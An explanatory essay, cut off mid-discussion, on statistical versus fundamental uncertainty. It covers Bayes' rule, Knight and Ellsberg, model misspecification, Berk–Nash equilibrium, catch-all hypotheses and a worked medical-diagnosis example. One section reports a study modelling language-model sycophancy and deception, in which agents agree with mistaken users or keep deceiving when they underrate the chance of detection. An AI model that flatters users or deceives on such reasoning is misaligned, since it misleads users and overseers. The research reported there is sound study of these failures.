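# Statistical and fundamental uncertainty: how an AI system should act when its hypotheses are incomplete

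## How does a known risk differ from a possibility nobody has modelled?

Statistical uncertainty is uncertainty about outcomes whose probabilities the decision maker takes as known. A roulette player faces it, as does an insurer with long records of house fires. Fundamental uncertainty is the possibility that the truth lies outside every hypothesis the decision maker holds. A doctor faces it when a patient has a disease that medicine has not yet described, and so does a diagnostic program whose list of diseases lacks the right one.

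Statistical and fundamental uncertainty both matter to any person or machine that has to act before all the facts are known. There is a short, standard method for handling statistical uncertainty, but there are several for fundamental uncertainty, and a long-running dispute over whether it needs its own method. The literature uses many terms for uncertainty beyond known risk, including Knightian uncertainty, ambiguity, deep uncertainty, model misspecification and ontological uncertainty. These terms don't all mean the same thing, since they sometimes refer to a known possibility whose probability is unknown and sometimes to a possibility missing from the model.

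### The standard recipe

A hypothesis is one candidate account of how things are, such as "this patient has pneumonia". All the candidates that a system considers make up its hypothesis set. The prior of a hypothesis is the probability the system gives it before some new piece of evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. (The direction matters: it is the chance of a cough given pneumonia, not of pneumonia given a cough.) The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in, and Bayes' rule gives it:

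posterior of h = (prior of h × likelihood of the evidence under h) ÷ (the sum of the same product over every hypothesis in the set)

Suppose an urn holds red and black balls, either in equal numbers or with three reds to every black, and each hypothesis has a prior of 0.5. Someone draws a red ball. The likelihood of this is 0.5 under equal numbers and 0.75 under three-to-one, so multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.25 and 0.375. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.625, gives posteriors of 0.4 and 0.6. The posteriors always add up to 1 because Bayes' rule divides by a total that covers only the hypotheses in the set.

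That takes care of belief. To choose an action, the system also needs utilities. A utility is a number for how good the result of an action would be if a given hypothesis were true, with higher numbers for better results. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, with the probability of each hypothesis as its weight:

expected utility of an action = the sum, over every h, of (probability of h × utility of the action if h is true)

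After the red draw, a bet worth 100 points if the urn is three-to-one and nothing otherwise has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100, or 60. The standard advice is to take the action with the highest expected utility. To follow it, a system needs a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, and a probability for each.

### When the probabilities are missing

The American economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of uncertainty without numbers. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. In Knight's view, measuring a chance requires knowing how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with the chance of a six on a fair die, or by counting, as with the chance of a fire. An insurer only needs to know about the group, even though nobody would swear that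 a particular building has a fixed chance of burning down today.

Other judgments have no such group of similar cases behind them. Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works. He adds up what he can and arrives at an estimate. He can't calculate how likely the estimate is to be wrong, and he can't look it up, because the situation is too unusual for anyone to have tabulated enough others like it. He will still have a feeling about how far to trust the estimate, and he will act on that feeling, which Knight thought was of great practical importance. Knight also conceded that the difference is one of degree, since no two insured houses are quite alike and hardly any decision lacks all precedent.

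In economics, Knight used the distinction to explain where profit comes from. A firm that knows its odds can spread its losses over many ventures and book them as an ordinary cost, so known odds leave no room for profit. Knight concluded that profit had to come from the part of the future whose odds a firm cannot know.

Knight thought, with some reservations, that the difference does not change how a person should act in a one-off decision. Suppose one man knows that an urn contains red and black balls but not how many of each, and another knows that there are three reds to every black. Knight argued that if the first man has to bet, he can only act as if the chances were equal.

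Forty years later Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found that thoughtful people often don't bet like that. His best-known urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in a proportion that nobody reveals. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four bets:

| Bet on | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
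|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people choose red over black, but "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". Each choice looks sensible by itself, but no single set of probabilities explains both. Let b and y be the probabilities of black and yellow; red has probability 1/3. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers red to black must think that 1/3 is greater than b. If the same person prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", they must also think that b + y is greater than 1/3 + y, which means that b is greater than 1/3. Neither the size of the prize nor ordinary dislike of risk explains the contradiction, since every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

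The choices break a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage had built into his theory of rational choice, the sure-thing principle. Within each pair, the two bets pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, so what happens on yellow shouldn't affect which of them a person prefers. (Savage himself, when Ellsberg tried such bets on him, was among the people who broke the rules and stuck to their choices.)

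People seem to prefer bets with a known probability of winning. Red wins with a probability of exactly 1/3, while black wins with anything from 0 to 2/3. "Black or yellow" wins with exactly 2/3, and "red or yellow" with anything from 1/3 to 1. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called the behaviour deliberate and orderly. He said that people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest, though they don't expect the worst. Some formal decision rules produce exactly these choices, but people disagree about whether a rational person should want such a rule. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a thesis at ETH Zürich, defends the choices as reasonable, at least when a lot is at stake, whereas someone who accepts Savage's axioms has to call them a mistake.

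### When the possibility itself is missing

A bettor facing Ellsberg's urn doesn't know the exact mix of balls but can list every possibility. The ball will be red, black or yellow, and there are between 0 and 60 black balls, which makes 61 possible contents. Formenti points out that the bettor's ignorance stays inside a known family of probabilities, which isn't generally true of decisions about health and disease. A disease nobody has listed is more like a green ball, a colour that none of the bettor's 61 possibilities includes.

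Knight's manufacturer is closer to the bettor than to the doctor. He doesn't know his odds, but he could name any of his possible results, from ruin to a handsome profit. Knight wrote that a business can work from probabilities if it knows all the alternatives and can find the probability of each, which makes a complete list a separate condition. Later, "for completeness", he added one more factor to his account of uncertainty, occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment, but he didn't develop the point. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, reads Knight as describing situations where the probability space is not given at all, so even the list of what could happen is missing. That reading is generous, because it fits Knight's brief remark about unexpected occurrences better than it fits his manufacturer.

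Economists now have a scheme with a separate place for models that may all be wrong. The economist Lars Peter Hansen distinguished its three kinds of uncertainty in 2014, and two years later he took them up again with Massimo Marinacci in a comment for a statistics journal: Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, discussed a dislike of unknown odds alongside the worry that a model may be wrong in ways its user can't specify. (With precise information about the flaw, they remarked, one would presumably just fix the model.) A model here means a probability distribution over what may happen. In lecture slides a year later, Hansen and Marinacci (2017), in *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification*, gave each layer a single line:

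- Risk is uncertainty within a model. The outcome is uncertain but its probability is known.
- Ambiguity is uncertainty across models. Several are on the table, and nobody knows what weight each one deserves.
- Misspecification is uncertainty about the models themselves, all of which are approximations with unknown flaws.

In this scheme, a decision maker facing ambiguity still assumes that one of the stated models is right. Decision theorists have often made that assumption, following the statistician Abraham Wald. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) drops it and builds a theory for decision makers who have a set of models and fear that none is correct. A set of hypotheses is misspecified if it does not contain the truth, whether or not anyone suspects it.

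Do people actually treat the layers differently? Ellsberg's urn can't answer this, because its possible contents are all on the table from the start and misspecification never comes up. So Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Three Layers of Uncertainty*, used decks of black and red cards. Their subjects were 125 university students in Italy, who could win €20 on the colour of a single card. One deck carried risk only: it had either 25% or 75% black cards, at even odds. The ambiguous deck had one of the same two proportions, at odds that the students didn't know. The third deck had at least a 50% chance of being one of those two, but it might also have some quite different proportion of black cards. (A parallel set of decks used 0% and 100%.)

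On average, the students would give up 8.4% of their expected payoff to avoid ambiguity and a further 5.3% to avoid misspecification. For an even chance of winning €20, which has an expected payoff of €10, that is 84 cents and then another 53. Follow-up experiments with risk professionals and with people online supported the same distinction. The laboratory sums were small, and the results are evidence about what people dislike. They don't establish that a careful decision maker ought to pay the extra 53 cents.

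Even the misspecified deck involves less uncertainty than a clinic, because the students might be wrong about the proportions, but the card had to be black or red. Much of the theory also assumes a fixed list of possibilities. Savage's framework starts from an exhaustive list of states of the world. The decision rule of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues guards against bad models by considering every possible probability distribution over a given list of states, but it never adds a state to that list.

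How to classify an unlisted disease depends on how someone sets the problem up. If each disease is treated as a model that assigns probabilities to test results and to recovery, an unlisted disease is a missing model, and the economists' term "misspecification" fits it well. The test results may all be familiar even though the disease that produced them is not. If the diseases are treated as the states, an unlisted disease is a missing state, and spreading probability over the listed states will never assign any to it.

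"Misspecification" can also refer to a milder fault than a missing hypothesis. The chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* treats it as uncertainty about likelihoods. In medical terms, that would include a system that has the right disease on its list but the wrong figure for how often the disease produces a fever. That system has a figure to correct, unlike one whose list omits the disease.

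The main difference is that a calculation can include a known risk but leaves out a possibility nobody has modelled. A rare disease on the list has a low probability, and a poorly studied one may have a probability that nobody can pin down, but the calculation can use both. What falls outside the specification is missing entirely and, in Fauriat's phrase, "does not appear as wider error bars". One of his examples is the financial risk models in use before 2008. By his account, they never generated a scenario in which mortgages failed in many regions at once.

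### Chance and lack of knowledge

Engineers and machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty differently, into aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric (or aleatory) uncertainty is variation that an analysis puts down to chance, like the fall of a die. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more information could reduce. These categories don't correspond to known risk and possibilities nobody has modelled.

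Suppose a patient certainly has one of two diseases, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Which disease it is has already been settled, and a good enough test would reveal it, so the doubt is epistemic. Yet the list is complete and the probabilities are known, so for the purpose of choosing a treatment this is ordinary statistical uncertainty. Aydogan and colleagues class risk as aleatoric, which fits a deck of cards better than it fits this patient. They reasonably class both ambiguity and misspecification as epistemic, but the label then covers both a doctor who can't decide between two diseases on the list and a doctor who suspects that the list is wrong. More data of the usual sort will probably help the first doctor, but it may not help the second, who needs a new hypothesis.

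Fauriat notes that uncertainty classed as chance in a coarse analysis can be classed as ignorance in a finer one. He adds a separate category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables and categories are adequate.

### A patient with A, B or something else

An invented case, with invented figures, helps show the difference in numbers. A system has to choose what to do for a patient who has condition A, condition B, or U, an unknown condition that stands for anything else the patient might have. The system can treat for A, treat for B, or refer, which means giving supportive care while a specialist takes over. The table gives the value of each action out of 100.

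| Action | Patient has A | Patient has B | Patient has U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for A | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Treat for B | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| Refer | 70 | 70 | 60 |

The right treatment is worth 90, and the treatment for the other listed condition is worth 40. Both treatments do badly against an unknown condition. Referral is never the best choice for a patient who clearly has A or B, perhaps because it delays the right drug, but it does much better than treatment if the patient has something else.

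Now suppose that the system, starting from its priors and using the test results, has arrived at a probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The expected utilities are:

- Treat for A: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40 = 85
- Treat for B: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 90 = 45
- Refer: 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 70 = 70

So the system treats for A. This is a reasonable way to handle doubt between A and B, because the calculation includes the one-in-ten chance of B, and a large enough chance of B would change the answer. If p is the probability of A, treating for A is worth 90p + 40(1 − p), which equals the 70 points for referral when p is 0.6. Above 0.6, the system treats for A. Below 0.4, it treats for B, by the same arithmetic with the two conditions swapped, and in between it refers. A system can therefore be cautious about a close call between two listed diseases without accounting for a disease that isn't listed.

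The three values in the column for U don't affect this result, because the probabilities of A and B already add up to 1, which leaves U with a weight of zero. If the value of treating A in that column were minus 1,000 instead of 10, the system would still get 85. But if the patient does have U, the system has chosen an action worth 10 when one worth 60 was available. It loses 50 points, compared with 20 for referring a patient who turns out to have A.

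The table has a column for U, which a real clinic would not have. A system whose hypotheses left out the right disease would have columns only for A and B, and would still calculate the expected utility of treating for A as 85. Somebody has to think of adding the extra column, and then has to assign values to treating a condition that nobody has described. Even with those values, the expected utility of treating for A depends on how much weight U should get, and the calculation that produced 85 gave U no weight.

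## What goes wrong when a system treats its list of hypotheses as complete?

The system in the invented case assigned A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. Suppose it started from equal priors of 0.5, and the patient's test results had a probability of 0.009 under A and 0.001 under B. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.0045 and 0.0005, which sum to 0.005, so the posteriors are 0.9 and 0.1. Now suppose instead the results had a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. The products are 0.45 and 0.05, which sum to 0.5, and the posteriors are again 0.9 and 0.1.

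If the likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.1, A predicts the results well. If they are 0.009 and 0.001, only about one patient in 110 with A and one in 1,000 with B would show such results, so neither condition explains them well. The posteriors are the same in both cases because they depend only on the ratio of the likelihoods, which is nine to one each time. The poor fit shows up in the prior-weighted sum of the likelihoods, which is 0.005 instead of 0.5, but Bayes' rule uses that sum only as a divisor. A system that keeps the posteriors and discards the sum loses the evidence that both hypotheses fit poorly, and it calculates an expected utility of 85 for treating A in either case.

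A small likelihood doesn't by itself show that the list is incomplete, though. Any exact sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰ even if the coin is fair, and a long enough list of test results is improbable under every disease. To judge whether 0.009 is suspiciously low, a system needs a test of fit or a catch-all hypothesis to compare it with, and Bayes' rule doesn't require either.

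### When the truth is on the list

Bayesian learning has strong guarantees when a problem is realizable, meaning that the truth is in the hypothesis set with a prior above zero. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published the best-known one in 1962. It applies to a system that averages its hypotheses, weighted by their priors, to get a probability for every possible future sequence of observations. If every event that the system gives probability zero really has probability zero, then, with probability one, the largest gap between the system's probability for any future event and the true probability shrinks to zero as observations come in.

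The condition holds under realizability, the assumption that the system gives the true hypothesis a nonzero prior. If that prior is 0.001, the probability the system assigns to any event is at least a thousandth of the true probability, so it can be zero only if the true probability is zero. A small prior slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

A system can also learn without meeting the condition. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on the theorem, simulates two learners who watch flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.65. One initially expects heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. Both spread their priors over every possible bias, so both give the exact value 0.65 zero probability, and the theorem does not apply. Their forecasts still converge on 0.65, as a different theorem predicts, partly because both priors include biases arbitrarily close to 0.65.

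All this concerns the long run, but a single patient provides only a handful of test results. The guarantee also covers only what happens under the policy the system actually follows. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to a theory called infra-Bayesianism, points out that an agent may keep false beliefs about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

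The same essay argues that realizability is extremely unrealistic, because a system can't hold a hypothesis that takes more computation than the system has, and the real world, which includes the system, takes more. One reader objected that a learner can sometimes identify the right hypothesis without being able to simulate it, by asking a question whose answer plainly differs from one candidate to another. That is true, but only if the right hypothesis is among the candidates. Even a diagnostic program, which doesn't need to model the whole world, would need a list of every disease its patients might have, and medicine has no such list.

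### Where belief goes when the truth is missing

Even when its list of hypotheses is incomplete, a Bayesian system's forecasts can't be much worse overall than those of any hypothesis on the list, whatever the data turn out to be. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes such a system as treating its hypotheses as experts and dividing its trust among them. If hypothesis A has a prior of 0.5, the system always gives the whole record of observations at least half the probability that A alone would give it.

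This protects a system against choosing badly from its list, but doesn't help if the true hypothesis is missing. According to the survey, the posterior may then oscillate forever, the probabilities may be badly calibrated, and estimates of hidden variables may be wrong. For example, a system might forecast test results quite well but still get the hidden variable, the patient's disease, wrong.

Statisticians have worked out where belief goes instead. They measure how far a hypothesis is from the truth by its Kullback–Leibler divergence:

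divergence of h from the truth = the sum, over every possible outcome, of (true probability × ln(true probability ÷ probability under h))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if h gives every outcome its true probability, and positive otherwise. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is 0.6, but a system considers only 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.023, for 0.7 and about 0.192 for 0.3. By this measure, 0.7 is much closer to the truth.

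Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth, a set he called the asymptotic carrier. If the model is correct, this set contains only the truth, so the posterior converges on it. The set may contain several hypotheses if the model is incorrect, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior keeps shifting among them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that the posterior also concentrates near the closest hypotheses in much larger models.

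*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives a short argument for why a system can become confident in a false hypothesis. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of their likelihoods, which adds a term to the log-odds. Over a long run, the average term approaches the difference between the two hypotheses' divergences from the true distribution. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the system considers only 0.7 and 0.3. The difference is then about 0.17 per toss. Starting from even odds, the log-odds in favour of 0.7 average about 17 after 100 tosses, which means odds of more than 20 million to one. The system is right to prefer 0.7 to 0.3, but because it treats its list as complete, it becomes almost certain that 0.7 is true.

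The "closest" hypothesis here is the one that best predicts the observations, regardless of what happens when the system acts on it. An unlisted disease might produce test results much like those of A, so the system becomes more confident in A even though the treatment for A is worth only 10 points out of 100 to the patient.

### A fair coin with two wrong explanations

Now suppose the coin is fair, but the system still allows only 0.3 or 0.7 as the probability of heads. Both hypotheses have the same divergence from the true distribution, about 0.087, so the evidence favours neither in the long run. Yet the system nearly always ends up confident in one of them instead of staying at even odds.

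Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 0.7/0.3, and each tail divides them by the same number, so each toss moves the log-odds up or down by 0.85. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the log-odds follow a random walk with no trend. Their typical distance from the starting point is 0.85 times the square root of the number of tosses. After 100 tosses this is about 8.5, which corresponds to odds of roughly 4,800 to one in favour of a false hypothesis.

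A split of 55 heads and 45 tails is enough to produce those odds. A fair coin gives a split at least that uneven in more than a third of 100-toss runs. In about three quarters of all 100-toss runs, the system ends with odds of at least 30 to one for one of its two hypotheses.

The hypothesis the system favours can also change even if the coin stays the same. If the system has seen 55 heads and 45 tails, and the next 100 tosses bring 43 heads and 57 tails, its odds go from 4,800 to one in favour of 0.7 to about 30 to one in favour of 0.3. Before the switch, the system would have paid almost 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, although the ticket was worth only 50 cents.

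*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses the same example with 0.2 and 0.8 as the possible probabilities of heads, where ten more heads than tails give odds of about a million to one. The problem is worst when the hypotheses are equally bad. If one is better, belief eventually concentrates on it, though this may take longer than it would if the truth were on the list.

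Biologists who use Bayesian methods to infer evolutionary trees from molecular sequences have long noticed that the posterior probabilities of particular trees come out implausibly high. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) suggests this happens because, when the candidate models are all nearly equally wrong, the method assigns high probability to one and rejects the others. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) adds that a moderate change in the data can easily move the probability to a different model. A biologist with only one dataset could not detect this instability from the posterior.

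If the system treats its list as complete, more testing can lead to a worse outcome for the invented patient. Suppose the system has equal priors and can repeat a test that comes out positive 70% of the time in patients with A and 30% of the time in patients with B. The patient has an unlisted condition that gives a positive result half the time. The system refers the patient only if its probability for A lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which here requires equal numbers of positives and negatives. The chance of an equal split is 25% after ten tests and 8% after 100. So the longer the system tests this patient, the less likely it is to refer them, although referral is worth 60 to the patient and either treatment is worth 10.

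### Runs that keep doubling

A longer list of hypotheses doesn't necessarily help. Laplace's rule gives the probability that a coin's next toss is heads as (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2). It follows from Bayes' rule when the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. That makes infinitely many hypotheses, but all of them assume that the tosses are independent and that the bias stays the same.

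*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* tries the rule on sequences that break the assumption of a constant bias. If heads and tails alternate, the estimate converges to one half, which misses the pattern, but no constant bias would do better. The rule does much worse when each run is twice as long as the one before (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on).

| Run just finished | Tosses so far | Heads so far | Probability of heads by Laplace's rule | Next run |
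|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 7 | 5 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 15 | 5 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 31 | 21 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 21 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

At the end of every run, the rule gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that is about to stop coming up. The estimate returns to even odds only after roughly the first third of the new run, and because the runs keep growing, each period of error is longer than the last. The estimate swings between one third and two thirds forever. Someone who guessed that each toss would match the one before would be wrong only five times in the first 63 tosses. Laplace's rule can't learn this pattern however long it runs, because every hypothesis behind it treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant.

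### When a system's own actions produce its data

A system that acts, rather than only observing, also affects what data it receives. Its false beliefs may lead it to choose actions whose results never show that those beliefs are false.

Esponda and Pouzo describe the stable points of this process. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, an agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and its beliefs are confined to the hypotheses closest to the truth, where "closest" takes account of how often the strategy uses each action. Actions that the agent never takes have no weight, so it can believe anything about them that its model allows. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners settles down at all, it settles on an equilibrium of this kind. (In the familiar Nash equilibrium, the beliefs have to be correct.)

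One of their examples builds on a story from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and watches him perform again. The two performances are independent, and the feedback has no effect. But the instructor assumes that the second performance will match the first, apart from luck and the effect of her feedback. Her model leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency of ordinary results to follow unusually good or bad ones.

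If a teacher criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, the criticised students will do better next time by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, and the praised students will do worse by the same amount. She concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, so she starts criticising some above-average performances too, even though unfair criticism damages her reputation. Her new results seem to confirm the theory. The less the damage to her reputation, the less she praises. If her model had one more parameter, for regression to the mean, she would learn from the same students that her feedback has no effect. She keeps using both praise and criticism, so her mistake doesn't come from a lack of experiments.

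In another example, a seller never settles on a single price. She can charge 2 or 10, and would sell 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, for revenues of 68 and 20. She believes demand follows a straight line, but the true line isn't among those she considers. If she always charges 2, the line that best fits her sales predicts a revenue of 100 at the high price, so she wants to try it. If she always charges 10, every line that fits predicts more than 50 at the low price, so she wants to go back. In the only equilibrium, she charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, which costs her only about 2% of her revenue.

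A wrong model may even do no harm. Esponda and Pouzo also describe a worker who thinks the marginal tax rate is constant when it rises with income. Under their assumptions, she eventually estimates the average marginal rate at her income correctly and chooses exactly the right amount of effort. Another worker, who confuses the marginal rate with the average rate, works too hard. The harm depends on whether the error distorts the comparison between actions, which can't be judged from a measure of fit alone.

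### Sycophantic and deceptive language models

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models, focusing on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In the paper's model, an agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them, and each answer earns approval with a fixed probability. The agent believes that the two probabilities must add up to 1, so it has no hypothesis in which both answers usually earn approval. If agreeing earns approval 70% of the time, the agent infers that correcting would earn it 30% of the time.

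The table gives the long-run behaviour that follows for some sample probabilities.

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Agent that knows both figures | Agent that assumes they add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | Corrects | Corrects |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | Corrects | Keeps doing whichever it has mostly done |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Corrects | Alternates |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Agrees | Agrees |

If agreeing earns approval 70% of the time and correcting earns it 90% of the time, an agent that assumes the two rates add up to 100% can get stuck on either action. If it always agrees, it sees 70% approval, infers 30% for correcting, and keeps agreeing, so it never learns that correcting would earn more. If it always corrects, it infers 10% for agreeing and keeps correcting. When the rates are 20% for agreeing and 40% for correcting, the agent keeps switching because the action it has been taking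 always looks worse than the other. Even when correcting earns more approval than agreeing, honesty is guaranteed only if correcting earns it more than half the time and agreeing less than half. Xu and colleagues get the same result for hallucination by replacing agreeing with a fluent falsehood and correcting with a less polished truth.

The mathematical result depends on an assumption about the agent's beliefs, and it doesn't show whether language models have such beliefs. To find out, Xu and colleagues ran experiments on six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They told each model to maximise a satisfaction score. The model then chose 50 times in a row whether to agree with a user's false claim or correct it, and could see its last ten choices and scores. The models mostly corrected the user when only correcting scored well, and mostly agreed when only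 agreeing did. Their behaviour varied a lot between runs when both choices scored well, and they switched between choices most when both scored badly.

That matches the predictions, and Xu and colleagues conclude that it rules out the standard account, in which agents know the true rewards. This conclusion seems too strong, because a model that just repeated an answer after a success and changed it after a failure would produce much the same pattern without assigning probabilities that add up to 1. The experiments also didn't train the models, which "learned" only from the history in their prompts.

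In a second model, an agent chooses between deception and honesty. Deception is worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it is detected, while honesty is always worth 10, so deception is better on average only if the chance of detection is below 0.45. Suppose the true chance is 0.9, but the agent can only consider chances of 0.1 or less. After being detected many times, its estimate settles at 0.1, the closest value it can consider. It then expects an average of 80 from each deception, when the true average is −80. An agent that can only consider chances above 0.45 stays honest whatever the evidence.

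In the experiments, models playing the overconfident agent kept deceiving nearly 100% of the time even when detection was certain. But Xu and colleagues had written the overconfidence into the prompt, which said that the risk was under 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". The result shows that these models will follow such an instruction against the evidence, but not that training gives models beliefs of this kind.

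Xu and colleagues recommend deliberately building a pessimistic agent, so that none of its hypotheses makes an unsafe action look worthwhile. Their agent is safe because its model excludes some possibilities, and it stayed honest even when the risk of detection was zero. Excluding possibilities may be a good tradeoff when it prevents deception, but a system with no hypothesis on which a medical treatment works will withhold it from patients it would cure.

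### Experiments among the wrong hypotheses

Deliberate experimentation seems like a way out of these traps, and Thompson sampling is a widely used method for it. At each step, the system draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current posterior, takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the result. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the system learns quickly, and its average regret (how much worse it does per step than if it always took the best action) falls towards zero.

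Dai (2025), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, studied what happens when the truth isn't on the list. The posterior still concentrates exponentially fast, but on a "pseudo-truth set" of false hypotheses that no other listed hypothesis beats in every case. It may keep moving within that set. In simulations of up to 20,000 steps, the system assumed that rewards followed a smooth curve with a single peak, while the true curve had a kink or a dip around the peak. The system's best estimate never settled. Its average regret levelled off above zero, so its total regret kept growing in proportion to time.

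The losses in the simulations were modest, and Dai calls the performance relatively robust. His theorem is less reassuring, because it only keeps the average regret below some constant, which any method does if the possible rewards are bounded. How much a system loses depends on what its list leaves out. Thompson sampling experiments less as the posterior narrows, and the posterior can quickly concentrate on a false hypothesis, as it did with the fair coin. The system then nearly always takes the action that is best under that hypothesis. Even before then, it only tries actions that look best under some listed hypothesis. It therefore never tries the best action for an unlisted condition unless that action is also best for a listed one, which referral was not in the case of the invented patient.

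## Can an "unknown condition" be given a probability?

Bayes' rule allows a system to add an entry to its list that means "none of the above". The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed such an entry for scientific theories in 1970 and called it the catch-all. It is true whenever every other hypothesis on the list is false, so a list that includes it can't be incomplete. In the invented case, the catch-all is U, the unknown condition. A system that gave U some probability would then put weight on the third column of its table of values.

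To do that, the system needs a prior for U and the likelihood of the patient's results given U, just as it does for A and B. Neither is easy to obtain. As Wenmackers and Romeijn recount in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), Shimony himself suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior.

Suppose the system goes ahead anyway and gives U a prior of 0.05. It shares the rest equally, so A and B get 0.475 each. The patient's results have a probability of 0.009 under A and 0.001 under B, as in the version of the case where neither condition explains them well. Multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.004275 for A and 0.000475 for B, which sum to 0.00475. If L is the probability of the same results under U, then the posterior probability of U is:

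u = 0.05L ÷ (0.05L + 0.00475)

| L | Probability of A | Probability of B | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

A is nine times as probable as B in every row, but u ranges from negligible to more than 0.5. Referral becomes a better option than treatment once u exceeds about 0.23, so the choice of L determines whether the patient is treated or referred.

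The catch-all makes the calculation reflect how well the listed conditions explain the results, which the two-condition calculation ignored. If A and B had predicted the results with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the constant in the formula would be 0.475 instead of 0.00475, and u couldn't rise above 0.095 even if L were 1. So U's probability can rise substantially only when the listed conditions explain the results badly, as it should for a catch-all.

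### A likelihood with no patients behind it

The likelihood of a fever under A comes from patients who turned out to have A: somebody counts how many of them had a fever. Nobody can do this for U, because there is no file of patients with a disease that nobody has identified. U isn't a single disease, either. Its likelihood is an average over everything the list leaves out:

L = the sum, over every unlisted condition, of (probability of that condition if the patient has something unlisted × probability of the results under that condition)

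Some unlisted conditions are in the textbooks, and a designer could look them up. For conditions that nobody has described, both factors are missing. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, quotes the philosopher Wesley Salmon on the "utter intractability" of the problem. Salmon argued that the catch-all is a long "either this or that" covering every hypothesis that nobody takes seriously, including those nobody has thought of yet.

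People who need a number use substitutes, such as a flat distribution, which treats every possible set of results as equally likely under U. With ten yes-or-no findings there are 1,024 possible sets, so L is about 0.001 and u is about 0.01. Suppose two of the ten findings, such as normal hearing, are present in every patient with A or B. Dropping them from the record doesn't change the likelihoods of A and B, but it leaves only 256 possible sets, so L rises to about 0.004 and u, the probability of an unknown disease, quadruples to about 0.04.

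Another substitute is the frequency of the results among all patients. If one patient in a hundred has results like these, L is 0.01 and u is 0.10. This frequency can at least be measured, but most of the patients it covers have known diseases. A third option is to ask a doctor to guess, but the builders of an early diagnosis program found that doctors' guesses can be poor even for diseases they see every week.

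### "Non-specific abdominal pain"

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues at the General Infirmary in Leeds developed the program and published a trial of it in 1972. It used Bayes' rule to diagnose sudden abdominal pain. In a later commentary, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, Hasman writes that the team took its probabilities from patient records. The program did significantly worse when the team used clinicians' estimates instead.

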